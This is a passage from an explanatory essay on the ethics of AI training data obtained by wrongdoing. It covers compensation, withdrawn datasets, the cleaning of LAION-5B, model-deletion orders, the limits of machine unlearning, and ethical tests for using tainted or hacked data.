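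Victims could instead receive access to what their data helped to make. Speakers of a neglected dialect might value free speech recognition, but prisoners would not benefit from a model that flags their calls. Henrietta Lacks's family had reason to want access, since some of her descendants could not afford health insurance while companies sold her cells. In 2013 the US National Institutes of Health gave the family a say over the cells' genome instead, and two relatives joined the committee that reviews researchers' requests to see it. The family received no money, but they gained some of the control that doctors had denied Lacks.

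Money and access don't amount to an admission of wrongdoing. After the judge approved the Bartz settlement, Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, stressed that a court had ruled training on books to be fair use, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Her legal point is sound, but it included no apology to authors for the piracy. The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study and their families won a $10 million settlement from the US government in 1974, but the president did not apologise until 1997, when eight of the men were still alive.

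Only a wrongdoer can apologise for the wrong itself. Butt discusses the philosopher Janna Thompson's suggestion that beneficiaries can regret how they got what they have without regretting that they have it. A hospital could express that regret to the 50,000 patients. By Butt's argument it should also do something about the wrong, and for patients who have no use for 60 pence, a demand that the company delete their records would be worth more.

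### Setting the amount

The Bartz settlement pays the same amount for every work, whether bestseller or obscure monograph, and regardless of what it added to any model. This flat rate is crude, but it avoids having to measure each work's contribution. It also fits the wrong, since Anthropic pirated each book in the same way.

Paying victims according to how much their data contributed to a model can give absurd results. In the imaginary corpus, the 400 documents from a prison clinic made up 0.004% of the total. If the model earned $100 million in profit, a proportional share would be $4,000, or $100 each for 40 prisoners on whom a doctor had tested drugs by force. Measuring what the model would lose without the documents is no better, because the payment would depend on what other sources contain rather than on what the doctor did to the men. The documents might be worth a great deal if they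 contain the only evidence of a dangerous drug interaction, or nothing if a clean source reports it too.

It makes more sense to base compensation on what happened to the victims and to use the gain only to limit what innocent beneficiaries pay. Even that limit is uncertain, because someone has to decide which gains come from the wrong. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, a philosophical essay, leaves that question for another paper and keeps to cases where the answer is fairly obvious. The answer is seldom obvious for a model trained on millions of documents.

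Small debts can add up. If 2,000 hospitals each gained £30,000 from the model trained on deceived patients' records, together they gained £60 million, or £1,200 for each patient. But collecting and sharing out money is expensive. The administrator of the Bartz settlement expected to spend about $15 million, roughly $31 for each listed work, so a similar scheme would be pointless when each hospital owes each patient 60 pence. Collecting one sum from the developer would be cheaper, and the developer could pass some of the cost on to its customers. In Germany, makers of copying devices pay a similar levy for private copying, which collecting societies share out among authors and musicians.

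The German levy is a price, because it pays for copying that the law permits. Compensation for a wrong shouldn't be a price, but it can become one if companies come to expect to pay it. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which some day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for extra care, and lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

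The Bartz settlement only partly resembles a price. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files, and owners gave up only their claims about its past acquisition and copying of listed books. They can still sue over its models' outputs and over anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners could also opt out, and about 100 authors and publishers who did so have filed their own lawsuits. The settlement would not give a rival permission to pirate the same books, even if the rival set aside $3,000 for each.

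A fixed payment would be more dangerous when the data is taken by coercion. If Securus could train on any call by paying the caller ten dollars afterwards, prisoners would be a little better off, but they would still have no acceptable way to refuse. The company would also have a reason to record as many calls as possible if each was worth more than ten dollars to it. A payment scheme for prisoners would have to include a right to keep their calls out of the training data without losing phone access.

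## Removing data and deleting models

A prisoner who wins the right to keep his calls out of an AI company's training data may find that the company trained a model on them years ago. The company could delete the recordings, but that wouldn't change the model. It could delete the model, but people who had nothing to do with the recordings may rely on it. Or it could try to remove the calls' influence from the model while preserving the rest of what it learned, which would suit nearly everyone if it worked.

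### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of about 100,000 people, for research on face recognition. The dataset was supposed to contain celebrities, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that it also included people who merely had to maintain an online presence. Researchers at Duke University released DukeMTMC, footage from eight cameras of over 2,700 people walking around the campus, for building systems that follow a person from one camera to the next. Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated how the creators had got the pictures and who was using them, and in 2019 both datasets went offline.

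Withdrawing a dataset can work by making the data hard to get or by making it clear to researchers that they shouldn't use it. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) concluded that the withdrawals of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did neither. Anyone could still download MS-Celeb-1M from two public archives. The original Duke videos had disappeared, but two datasets made from them were still available. The three researchers sampled 20% of the papers they had collected and found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample was typical, the full collection contained about 270 and 365 uses from that year.

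Some of the derivatives had worthy aims, such as RFW, a dataset that researchers built from the withdrawn Microsoft photographs to test whether face recognition is fair. Others had trained models on the photographs and posted the models online. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 collections of such models, and just three carried the same restriction. In an online discussion of whether data licences also cover models, someone answered that nearly everybody assumes they don't, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did."

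Nobody had clearly told users to stop using the datasets. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) quotes Microsoft's explanation that it had retired the website "because the research challenge is over." One of the Duke dataset's creators apologised and admitted breaking the ethics review rules, but not through an official channel. The licences disappeared along with the websites, so a student who found a copy elsewhere might never learn that there had been a problem. Microsoft and Duke could have left up a page explaining the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues compare the problem to that of retracted papers, which scientists keep citing, and want conferences to check which datasets authors have used.

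*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* found only four projects on GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier count. But the 2023 paper used a different search, so the drop may not be real.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with captions, which the non-profit LAION published for training image models. Developers who use it download the pictures themselves. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the list for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and published the results in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset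 Powering AI Images Removed*.

LAION took the dataset down at once. It complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair because an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner. But 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that such images might get into their datasets.

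LAION (2024) describes how it cleaned the list without looking at any illegal pictures. Child protection organisations in Britain and Canada keep hashes of known illegal pictures, which are short codes calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can turn the code back into the picture. LAION compared the codes it had already calculated for the pictures in its dataset with about 16 million from the two organisations and with others from Thiel. It removed the 2,236 links that matched, about one in 2.6 million. As a precaution, it also removed some 65 million entries that its filters rated as probably pornographic and whose captions contained suspicious words. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions.

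The extra deletions also let people with copies of the old list clean them without LAION publishing the 2,236 links, which would have given abusers a guide to the pictures. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and remove every link that is missing from the new one. The illegal links are hidden among the tens of millions of harmless ones that were also deleted.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, and notes that many of the links are probably dead. The dataset may contain more abuse images, because the codes that LAION compared match only identical files and can miss a resized copy, and nobody has a code for a picture that no organisation has found. Thiel supplied codes for 3,114 images, and LAION matched 1,714 of them.

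### Why abuse images are a special case

Copying a photograph of a child's abuse harms the child further, because another stranger can now see the abuse, whereas copying the Dachau cooling curve does nothing further to the men in the tank. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court reasoned that each viewing in a sense repeats the abuse. Possessing such a picture is a crime in most countries, whatever the owner means to do with it. A developer who downloaded the abuse images in LAION-5B therefore did wrong before training began, even if unknowingly, and the value of the data could not justify it.

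The pictures can also harm their subjects through the model. Thiel warns that duplicates of a picture reinforce the images of particular victims. Duplicates also make a model more likely to memorise a picture, and a model that reproduced one would be creating new abuse images. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports unproven allegations in a lawsuit that xAI trained its chatbot on abuse images and that the chatbot recreated the abuse of real victims.

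Cleaning the dataset protects the children in the pictures, but it doesn't stop a model from producing sexual images of invented children, or of real children whose ordinary photographs someone has uploaded. Thiel explains that a model can combine what it has learned about sex with what it has learned about children. Developers would therefore have to change the model or block its output even if the training data had never contained an abuse image.

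The new dataset also did not change the models that developers had already trained. Stanford recommended that image generators built on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel named an old, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. Runway removed it from the sharing site Hugging Face eight months after the report and the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset, so people had plenty of time to download it first. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old research models, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

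### American orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, introduced a stronger remedy in 2019. Cambridge Analytica had used an app to collect data about Facebook users and their friends, after telling users that it would not collect anything that identified them. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part, from" it (quoted in Mintz, 2024). This is a model deletion order, and lawyers often call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The company had already closed, so the order did not affect its business.

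The photo storage app Everalbum used customers' pictures to develop its own face recognition, while telling them that the feature worked only if they turned it on. For most customers, it was on by default and they could not turn it off. Under a settlement in January 2021, the company had ninety days to destroy every model it had developed wholly or partly with the wrongly collected data.

In 2022 the FTC applied similar terms to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. WW had allegedly collected children's information without properly notifying their parents or getting the parents' consent. The order again covered models as well as records.

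In its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, by contrast, the FTC objected mainly to how the company used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff stopped a Black woman whom it had matched to a picture of someone described as a white woman with blonde hair. The order, announced in December 2023, required Rite Aid to delete the photographs of customers and any models derived from them, and to tell outside firms that had received the photographs to do the same. But Rite Aid had got the software from suppliers, so the order may not have affected the model that produced the false matches.

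The FTC was still issuing deletion orders in 2024 but has since moved away from them. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, on the grounds that the case burdened innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). That order had not required Rytr to delete a model, but the reasoning suggests that the FTC is less willing to impose drastic remedies. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. On the same day the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over their handling of personal data without ordering any deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy didn't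 require deletion either, although the FTC had ordered it when WW broke the same kind of rule.

Regulators elsewhere have taken up the idea. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that the payment service Kakao Pay had passed the details of about 40 million users to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely people were to run short of money, and the regulator ordered it to destroy the model. European data protection authorities can also order a company to erase a model, according to the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion.

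### When deletion helps the victims

In *The Deletion Remedy*, the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) describes ordering the deletion of any model made even partly from wrongly obtained data as a "no bad bytes" rule. He would instead ask first how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if the share is small, deletion might still be right, depending on how blameworthy the company was, who would suffer, and whether a milder remedy would do. *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), also by Wilf-Townsend, argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI.

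The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, reviewing Wilf-Townsend's article for the online journal Jotwell, objects that his test would bring back a problem that deletion avoids. An attraction of deletion is that nobody has to put a price on the harm, but under the test someone would have to calculate the data's share of the model's value. She seems to be right about large models, because it is difficult to measure what a source contributes to them. But courts could often apply the test without much measurement. Nearly all the value of Securus's first model as a tool for monitoring prisoners comes from their calls, for example, while one stolen diary's share of a chatbot's value is close to zero by any method of calculation.

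The value of the data is also the wrong starting point if the aim is to help the people the collector wronged. Deletion helps them if the model exposes them or if others use it against them. The prisoner whose psychiatric notes a model can reproduce needs the developer to stop distributing it, even though his notes are worth nothing to the developer. Prisoners would also benefit from the deletion of Securus's model, which is used to monitor their calls. Deleting Unit 8200's model would similarly benefit Palestinians, although no authority is likely to order that.

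The case of the 50,000 patients whose records a company got by pretending to audit their clinics is harder. If the model cannot reproduce any record, destroying it would give the patients no practical benefit. Some might still reasonably want the company to lose what it gained by lying, and a regulator should ask them. Ordering the model destroyed may also protect other patients by deterring similar deception. Otherwise, the order would serve only as punishment, and it would punish the hospitals as well as the company.

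The hospitals' loss depends on the timing. A hospital that can switch to the best honestly trained model on the day of the deletion loses only £30,000 a year. If the order takes effect overnight and the replacement takes six months, the hospital loses half a year's savings, or £200,000, and some patients who could have stayed at home may return to hospital. A deadline like Everalbum's ninety days would spare the hospitals much of this loss. The deadline should be shorter if the model exposes people, and there should be no delay for abuse images.

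Christina Lee, whose work Kaminski also reviews, points out that deletion often misses the wrongdoer. One company may collect the data, another train a model on them, and a third adapt the model for hospitals. Destroying the hospital version may not affect the collector. Deletion may also hurt people who use the underlying model for something unrelated. Lee thinks orders against harmful models are more like product recalls, which can start with a warning or a repair and go as far as ending sales and refunding buyers. This approach makes sense for a model that exposes people, because a developer may be able to repair it. Repair is a much less satisfying response to a company that lied to get its data, since the company could keep nearly everything it gained.

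### How machine unlearning works

The only sure way to remove the influence of some data from a model is to retrain it without them. Machine unlearning aims for the same result with less computation. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes preparing for deletion before training. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers by a vote. If someone asks for a document to be removed, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. The developer can also save copies of each model during training and restart from the last one made before the document was used.

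Retraining only the model that was trained on the document does remove it, but this works better for a single diary than for an archive. If the 400 documents from the prison clinic had been scattered at random, the chance that a given part contained none of them would be 0.9⁴⁰⁰, which is practically zero, so the developer would have to retrain all ten models. Ten models each trained on a tenth of the data are also likely to be worse than one trained on all of it, especially at rare facts.

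Most developers have a single finished model and can only adjust it. They first collect a "forget set", such as the clinic's documents, and a "retain set" of ordinary text that represents what the model should still know. In the simplest kind of unlearning, the computer reverses the usual training step for the forget set and keeps it for the retain set:

new w = w + η × (∂L_forget/∂w) − η × λ × (∂L_retain/∂w)

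L_forget and L_retain are the model's errors on the two sets, η is again the step size, and λ sets how strongly the developer protects the rest of the model's knowledge. The developer repeats this step until the model does badly on the forget set. The error −log p has no upper limit, so the developer has to decide when to stop. If the process runs too long, the model may start to write nonsense about everything.

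To unlearn data in this way, the developer must find the tainted documents and train on them again, which for abuse images would mean possessing them. Some methods avoid this. The one in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, requires only the name of what an image generator should stop drawing. But it targets a kind of picture, while a victim may want one particular photograph removed.

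Unlearning should leave a model as it would have been without the tainted data, so the model should keep any facts it would have learned from clean documents. Clean documents also mention quinine's side effect, so a developer who made the model forget it would have removed too much and might endanger a patient.

### What remains after unlearning

*TOFU* (2024), by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, tests whether models can be made to forget part of their training data. The researchers invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Because the authors were imaginary, the models could not have learned about them anywhere else. The researchers then tried to make the models forget some of the authors, and compared the results with models that had never been trained on those authors. None of the methods they tried came close to matching the comparison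 models without damaging other abilities. Real facts may be even harder to remove, since they usually appear in training data many times and in many forms.

A model can also seem to have forgotten more than it has. *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, described a way to make a Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books with about an hour of extra training on one processor. When asked to continue a scene, the model wrote something generic. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested the same model in other ways. The model answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original did, and it had lost some knowledge of related subjects that the training was not meant to remove.

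Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger devised a stricter test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After unlearning, they retrained each model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, then tested it on others that could not be inferred from those. Retraining would not have helped if the facts had been removed, but the models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

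Sometimes unlearned knowledge returns without anyone trying to recover it. People often store a model's weights less precisely so that it will run on a cheaper computer. If unlearning has changed a weight from 0.1234 to 0.1241, rounding both to 0.12 undoes the change. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, reports that models which had kept their general abilities after unlearning retained about 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits. In the experiments with commercial models, further training on other text similarly led them to recite long passages from books, though their developers had blocked those passages rather than unlearned them.

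*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a more durable method. Researchers first suppress the unwanted knowledge, then train a partly scrambled copy of the model on the suppressed model's answers. Since those answers don't contain the knowledge, the copy doesn't relearn it. On small test problems, the copy resisted attempts to recover the knowledge about as well as a model trained from scratch on clean data, and took 60 to 80% as much computing to train. So for now, removing knowledge thoroughly may take nearly as much computing as retraining.

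Even shallow unlearning gives some protection to the man in the psychiatric notes. If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and only lets people ask questions, nobody outside can retrain or shrink the model to recover the notes, and a filter on the answers adds protection. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can retrain or shrink the model, so he has good reason to demand one retrained without the notes, though copies of the old one will still exist. Unlearning the drug interaction would protect none of the men on whom the clinic's doctor tested drugs, and patients would lose a warning that could save their lives.

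### Keeping records for study

Deletion can also destroy evidence. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, whom Peng and colleagues quote, worry that when a dataset disappears while systems built from it are still in use, researchers can't study what those systems learned. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reported pornography and racist stereotypes in LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. They still opposed withdrawing it, partly because researchers struggle to get access to such datasets, and wanted a stricter licence instead. As with ImageNet, outsiders could find the problems in LAION-5B only because its makers had published it.

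Past cases support keeping records. Leo Alexander could describe the Dachau experiments because soldiers had recovered Himmler's archive, and historians are now using preserved mortuary registers to identify people whom the Vienna anatomists dissected. Reading such records to find out what happened does not give future collectors a reason to abuse anyone, and it doesn't turn the records into a product. A dataset can therefore consistently be kept for study and barred from training.

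It is less clear how to enforce the bar. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only research, but companies could still use models trained on it. LAION requires users of its cleaned dataset to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research, but once they have downloaded it, LAION can't see what they do with it. It would be safer for a library or university to hold the files on its own computers and let approved researchers search them there without taking copies, though this would be slower and more expensive. The same institution could hold a sealed copy of a model that a regulator has ordered its developer to destroy, so that victims who come forward later can find out whether it had memorised anything about them.

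People may not want anyone to keep records of them, even for study. The man who found his childhood pictures in Polish textbooks has a good reason to want every copy gone, and a historian can learn what happened from a list of the books, their dates and the hospitals involved. The organisations that LAION worked with already keep a similar record of abuse images, in the form of codes. A developer can use these to check whether a known picture was in its training data without anyone having to look at the child again.

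## Conditions under which use could be permissible

A library that keeps a tainted dataset for study has to decide who may use it and for what. Doctors, bioethicists and computer scientists have proposed tests for such decisions. Most of these tests start with a presumption against using tainted data but allow exceptions, and they differ in how strong the case for an exception has to be.

### The American Medical Association's rule

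In 1997 the American Medical Association's delegates asked for a policy forbidding doctors to use any material, including books and atlases, produced by methods that violated the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that judges set out after the trial of the Nazi doctors. The association's ethics council advised against a complete ban in a 1998 report, reprinted in the AMA's *Release of Data from Unethical Experiments* (2022). Doctors still rely on knowledge that would fail present standards, such as the anatomy that Andreas Vesalius published in 1543 after dissecting executed criminals. The council also worried that people might mistake doctors' silence about the experiments for denial that they had happened.

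In its current rule, Opinion 7.2.2, the AMA holds that doctors should "virtually never" publish data from experiments as cruel as the Nazi ones or the Tuskegee syphilis study. If ethically sound data would achieve the same ends, doctors must use those. Using or publishing the tainted findings may be permissible only if all of the following are true:

1. Rigorous scientific analysis has validated the data.
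2. They are the only data of their kind available.
3. People would certainly die without the knowledge.

Doctors who write, review or edit work containing data from unethical studies should disclose that the studies fall short of present ethical standards, and describe and acknowledge what was unethical about them. They should also give compelling reasons for releasing or citing the data, and pay respect to the victims.

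The word "certainly" makes the third condition very hard to meet. Schweikart and Chaet (2021), in *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions*, mention the operation in which a surgeon found a nerve with the help of Pernkopf's atlas, and leave open whether its use was justified. Read strictly, the condition would have forbidden using the atlas, because the patient risked losing her leg, not her life. The 1998 council called the atlas replaceable, but the council described the paintings as photographs taken during Nazi experiments, so it may not have examined the book closely.

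### Who collected the data, and who gains

Kirkwood, in *When Research Serves Good Purposes*, argues that the AMA does too little to help past victims or prevent new abuses. He also wants researchers to ask who collected the data. He is more lenient about records made by fellow victims, such as those of the Jewish doctors in the Warsaw Ghetto. If an oppressor collected the data, he argues, the data must offer a significantly higher benefit than any other data that are "available or collectable". The word "collectable" is useful because it stops researchers from calling data irreplaceable when nobody has tried to gather them ethically.

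Kirkwood also asks who would gain from the data and how much. He says researchers should check that the perpetrators' families would not profit, a concern he thinks could matter more in future because of patents and private ownership. He also says the work should improve health for every social and economic class, and suggests directing the benefits to the victims' descendants or to the group the victims belonged to. These aims can conflict, because a treatment for a disease found mostly in the victims' community would benefit the people with the best claim to it but would not improve everyone's health.

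Farahani and Janhonen would give the decision to a new institute under UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. The institute would keep a registry of unethical research that still has scientific value. Anyone who wanted to use the data would need approval from a board of bioethicists, doctors, biomedical specialists and representatives of the victims. Authors who cited the research would mark each citation as unethical research, leave out the original researchers' names, and be encouraged to pledge time or money to the institute.

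The research would also have to be expected to produce a minimum number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. If a warning about two drugs saved ten people, who each lived another 20 years at 80% of full health, it would be worth 10 × 20 × 0.8 = 160 QALYs. Farahani and Janhonen don't propose a number for the minimum. Judging research by its total QALYs would also favour common, mild complaints over rare, serious ones. A remedy that gave 0.01 QALYs to each of 100,000 people with mild headaches would score 1,000, while one that gave five QALYs to each of ten people with a rare and deadly disease would score 50.

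### Hacked and leaked data

Ienca and Vayena (2021), in *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, compare data that hackers have stolen and published with data from the Nazi experiments. They conclude that research with hacked data is unethical by default but that a formal ethics assessment can justify exceptions, according to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?* The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* sets out their six requirements:

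1. **Uniqueness.** Researchers can show that they could not have collected the data by conventional methods.
2. **Benefit.** The research has high social value, and its benefits clearly outweigh the possible harms.
3. **Consent.** Researchers get explicit, informed consent from anyone the data identify. If that is impossible, they go ahead only if the risk is minimal and the benefits are obvious.
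4. **Traceability.** They record how and where they obtained all the data.
5. **Privacy.** They state when they have used identifiable data without consent, and what they did to protect the people concerned.
6. **Approval.** An ethics committee reviews the project.

Ienca gave a slightly different list in ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. He said that the research must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already had, but did not mention consent. The two lists may have much the same effect in practice, because researchers can seldom ask thousands of people whose data was hacked for permission and so will nearly always rely on the exception for minimal risk. Ienca added that the criteria could in principle apply to other tainted data, including data from the Nazi experiments.

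In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (2017), Cambridge computer scientists Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues studied 28 works on material such as stolen passwords, leaked diplomatic cables and the Panama Papers. Of these, 24 did not mention an ethics board and two reported that a board had exempted them. The other two had approval, but only because they also included surveys or other research on people. Twelve works had a section on ethics, which is probably a higher share than usual because Thomas and colleagues had chosen papers that discussed the subject.

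They also assess the reasons researchers gave for using the data. "Others have used it before" is a poor argument, because the earlier work may have been unethical too. "It is already public" is not sufficient, because a new analysis can identify people who had not been identified before. They take more seriously the argument that people who defend against criminals need the data criminals already use, such as stolen passwords. They also accept the argument that research may be impossible without the data, provided that the research benefits the public and does no further harm.

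Thomas and colleagues want researchers to identify everyone the work could affect, consider consent, look for possible harms and guard against them, avoid burdening one social group unfairly, and show that the work is in the public interest. They set no threshold for how well a project must do on these points. Their survey includes Poor and Davidson, who were studying the crowdfunding site Patreon when hackers published its entire database, including private messages. The pair decided against using the hacked data, concluding that "we want this data but we don't need it", since they could collect what they needed from the site's public pages.

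### Hacked extremist forums

Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ethical Conundrums* how they got permission from an Australian university's ethics committee to use hacked data to study which kinds of online behaviour come before violence by far-right extremists. One source was Iron March, a neo-fascist discussion board with more than 1,500 user accounts, whose whole database appeared online in 2019. The other was Gab, a lightly moderated social network. The activist group that held the Gab data, which contained more than 40 million posts, released it only to journalists and researchers it had checked.

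The team answered Ienca and Vayena's six requirements in turn. They argued that the data were unique because Gab now blocks researchers from copying its pages, and because Iron March's members had apparently written without worrying that the police or academics might read their posts. The benefit was a better understanding of a movement that threatens people's lives and rights. To protect privacy, they promised to replace usernames, study patterns instead of individuals, and avoid quoting posts. They documented how they got the data, but thought that this alone did not make the research ethical.

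Waldek and colleagues asked the committee to waive the consent requirement. Asking the users would have meant identifying thousands of people, which could have broken privacy law. It could also have shamed or frightened people who had since left the movement, and exposed the researchers to harassment. These are good reasons. The researchers also argued that extremists would be unlikely to agree to research that worked against their aims. That is a much weaker reason, since the purpose of asking for consent is to let people refuse.

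The committee's chair advised the team before they applied, and the committee approved the project. The approval shows that a project can meet the six requirements, though another committee might have decided differently.

### Where the tests agree and conflict

All the tests require openness about where the data came from. They differ on most other points.

| Test | Must the data be irreplaceable? | What benefit is enough? | What do the people in the data get? | Who decides? |
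|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | Yes | Preventing certain deaths | Respect and acknowledgement | Authors, reviewers and editors |
| Kirkwood | Yes, or far better than the alternatives if an oppressor collected them | Better health for all classes | Benefits for descendants or their group, if possible | Researchers |
| Ienca and Vayena | Yes | High social value that clearly outweighs the harm | A choice, or else minimal risk; privacy | An ethics committee |
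| Farahani and Janhonen | Not a stated condition | A minimum number of QALYs | Representatives on the board | An international board |
| Thomas and colleagues | A reason in favour, not a requirement | Public interest greater than the harm | Safeguards against further harm | An ethics board, then editors |

These differences would change the verdict on the extremist study. The project satisfied a committee that used Ienca and Vayena's requirements, but it would fail the AMA's, because nobody could show that people would certainly die without it. On Farahani and Janhonen's board, the victims' representatives would have to speak for neo-fascists, because the hackers wronged the users of Iron March. Giving victims a say is easiest to defend when the people who were wronged are also the people at risk from the research, which was not the case here.

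### Camp records, prison calls and pirated novels

Suppose a medical library has scanned two million articles and books, including Leo Alexander's report on Dachau and the 45 or so post-war articles that used or cited Nazi data. A company wants to train a medical model on all of it. The Dachau measurements fail the AMA's test because doctors have better evidence for most of what they show, and it is not certain that anyone would die without the rest. The 1998 council allowed doctors to cite some generally accepted historical data without a disclaimer, but it had a separate and much stricter rule for Nazi data. Kirkwood's test and Ienca and Vayena's test lead to the same result. The company would lose almost nothing by leaving out these documents, which number fewer than fifty.

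The measurements are also evidence of a crime, and a model trained on nothing about Dachau would be worse at explaining what happened there. The company can avoid this by excluding the doctors' results as medical evidence while keeping the trial records and histories that describe the experiments. None of the tests forbids learning about the abuse, and the AMA's duty to describe it implies that people will learn about it.

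Securus's use of prison calls to train its model fails all the tests. The company could not show that anyone would certainly die without training on the calls, though it might say that the model prevents killings. It cannot claim that consent is impossible to get, because it could ask each prisoner who picks up the phone. It also collected the data itself and profits from them, the kind of gain that worries Kirkwood. Even Thomas and colleagues' more flexible approach counts against the company, since the prisoners bear the whole burden and the model makes their position worse. An outside researcher who wanted to know how often the company had recorded calls to lawyers would have a much better case, especially if she could count them from the numbers dialled without listening to anything.

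The uniqueness requirement is enough to rule out using pirated novels, because a developer can buy the book or, if it is out of print, scan a library copy. A QALY threshold doesn't help here, since almost no novel would meet it, whether bought or stolen. Research about the piracy differs because it can require information about the pirated collection itself. To measure how much of a pirated collection a model had memorised, researchers needed to know which books it contained, though they could have taken the text from bought copies.

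### One study and one general-purpose model

Waldek and colleagues could tell their committee what they hoped to learn, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, because people will use the model for everything from insurance letters to medical advice. The developer could claim that almost any source might help to save a life, and no committee could check that claim. If the committee demanded proof for each source, almost all would fail, including some that the developer had gathered properly.

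The tests also assume that someone can look at the data before deciding. At one minute per document, reviewing a corpus of ten million would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Committees would have to review whole sources instead, as the Australian one did with Gab's 40 million posts. This works if a source has a single history, but less well for a web crawl, where a stolen diary may sit among millions of harmless pages.

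Developers would also find it harder than researchers to keep a promise about later use. The Australian team could promise not to quote posts because they controlled what they published, but a developer who releases a model's weights cannot control what strangers get the model to write. The developer cannot promise minimal risk before training either, because nobody yet knows which passages the model will memorise.

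One way around these problems is to apply the tests to a particular finding. In the imaginary corpus with 400 documents from a prison clinic, the valuable finding was that two drugs interact dangerously. Doctors could check that finding, ask whether it met the AMA's conditions, and publish a warning that explained how the clinic's doctor had discovered it. Developers could then train on the warning and leave out the archive, including the psychiatric notes. If the useful part were thousands of measurements that nobody could sum up in a warning, a developer could train a separate model for one medical purpose, keep its weights private, and ask a committee to review it like any other study. Either approach would still let people benefit from what the doctor did to the prisoners, so the victims or their families should have a say.

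### Who should decide

In 2019 researchers presented a paper at a leading language-processing conference on a program that predicted a defendant's prison term for each charge. They had trained the program on case records published by the Supreme People's Court of China. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) asked whether the conference should have accepted the 2019 paper and who should have decided.

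Leins and colleagues assessed the dataset with the kind of questions that Gebru and colleagues had proposed for datasheets. The paper describing the dataset did not mention any ethical review or any attempt to notify the defendants. The dataset omitted first names but kept surnames and places, which might identify people from small communities. If a court later cleared someone, the dataset could still list that person as guilty. Leins and colleagues also doubted that anyone should use programs to decide questions of liberty at all.

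The case records may not be tainted, since many countries publish court judgments and the researchers coerced nobody. Much of the objection was to the program's purpose. But the field had few procedures for deciding such questions, and the conference's instructions to authors gave reviewers no ethical grounds for rejecting a paper. The next year's organisers asked authors to discuss ethical issues and reserved the right to reject papers over them. Leins and colleagues thought this was an important first step, but they doubted that the association behind the conference should act as an ethical gatekeeper or had the resources to do so.

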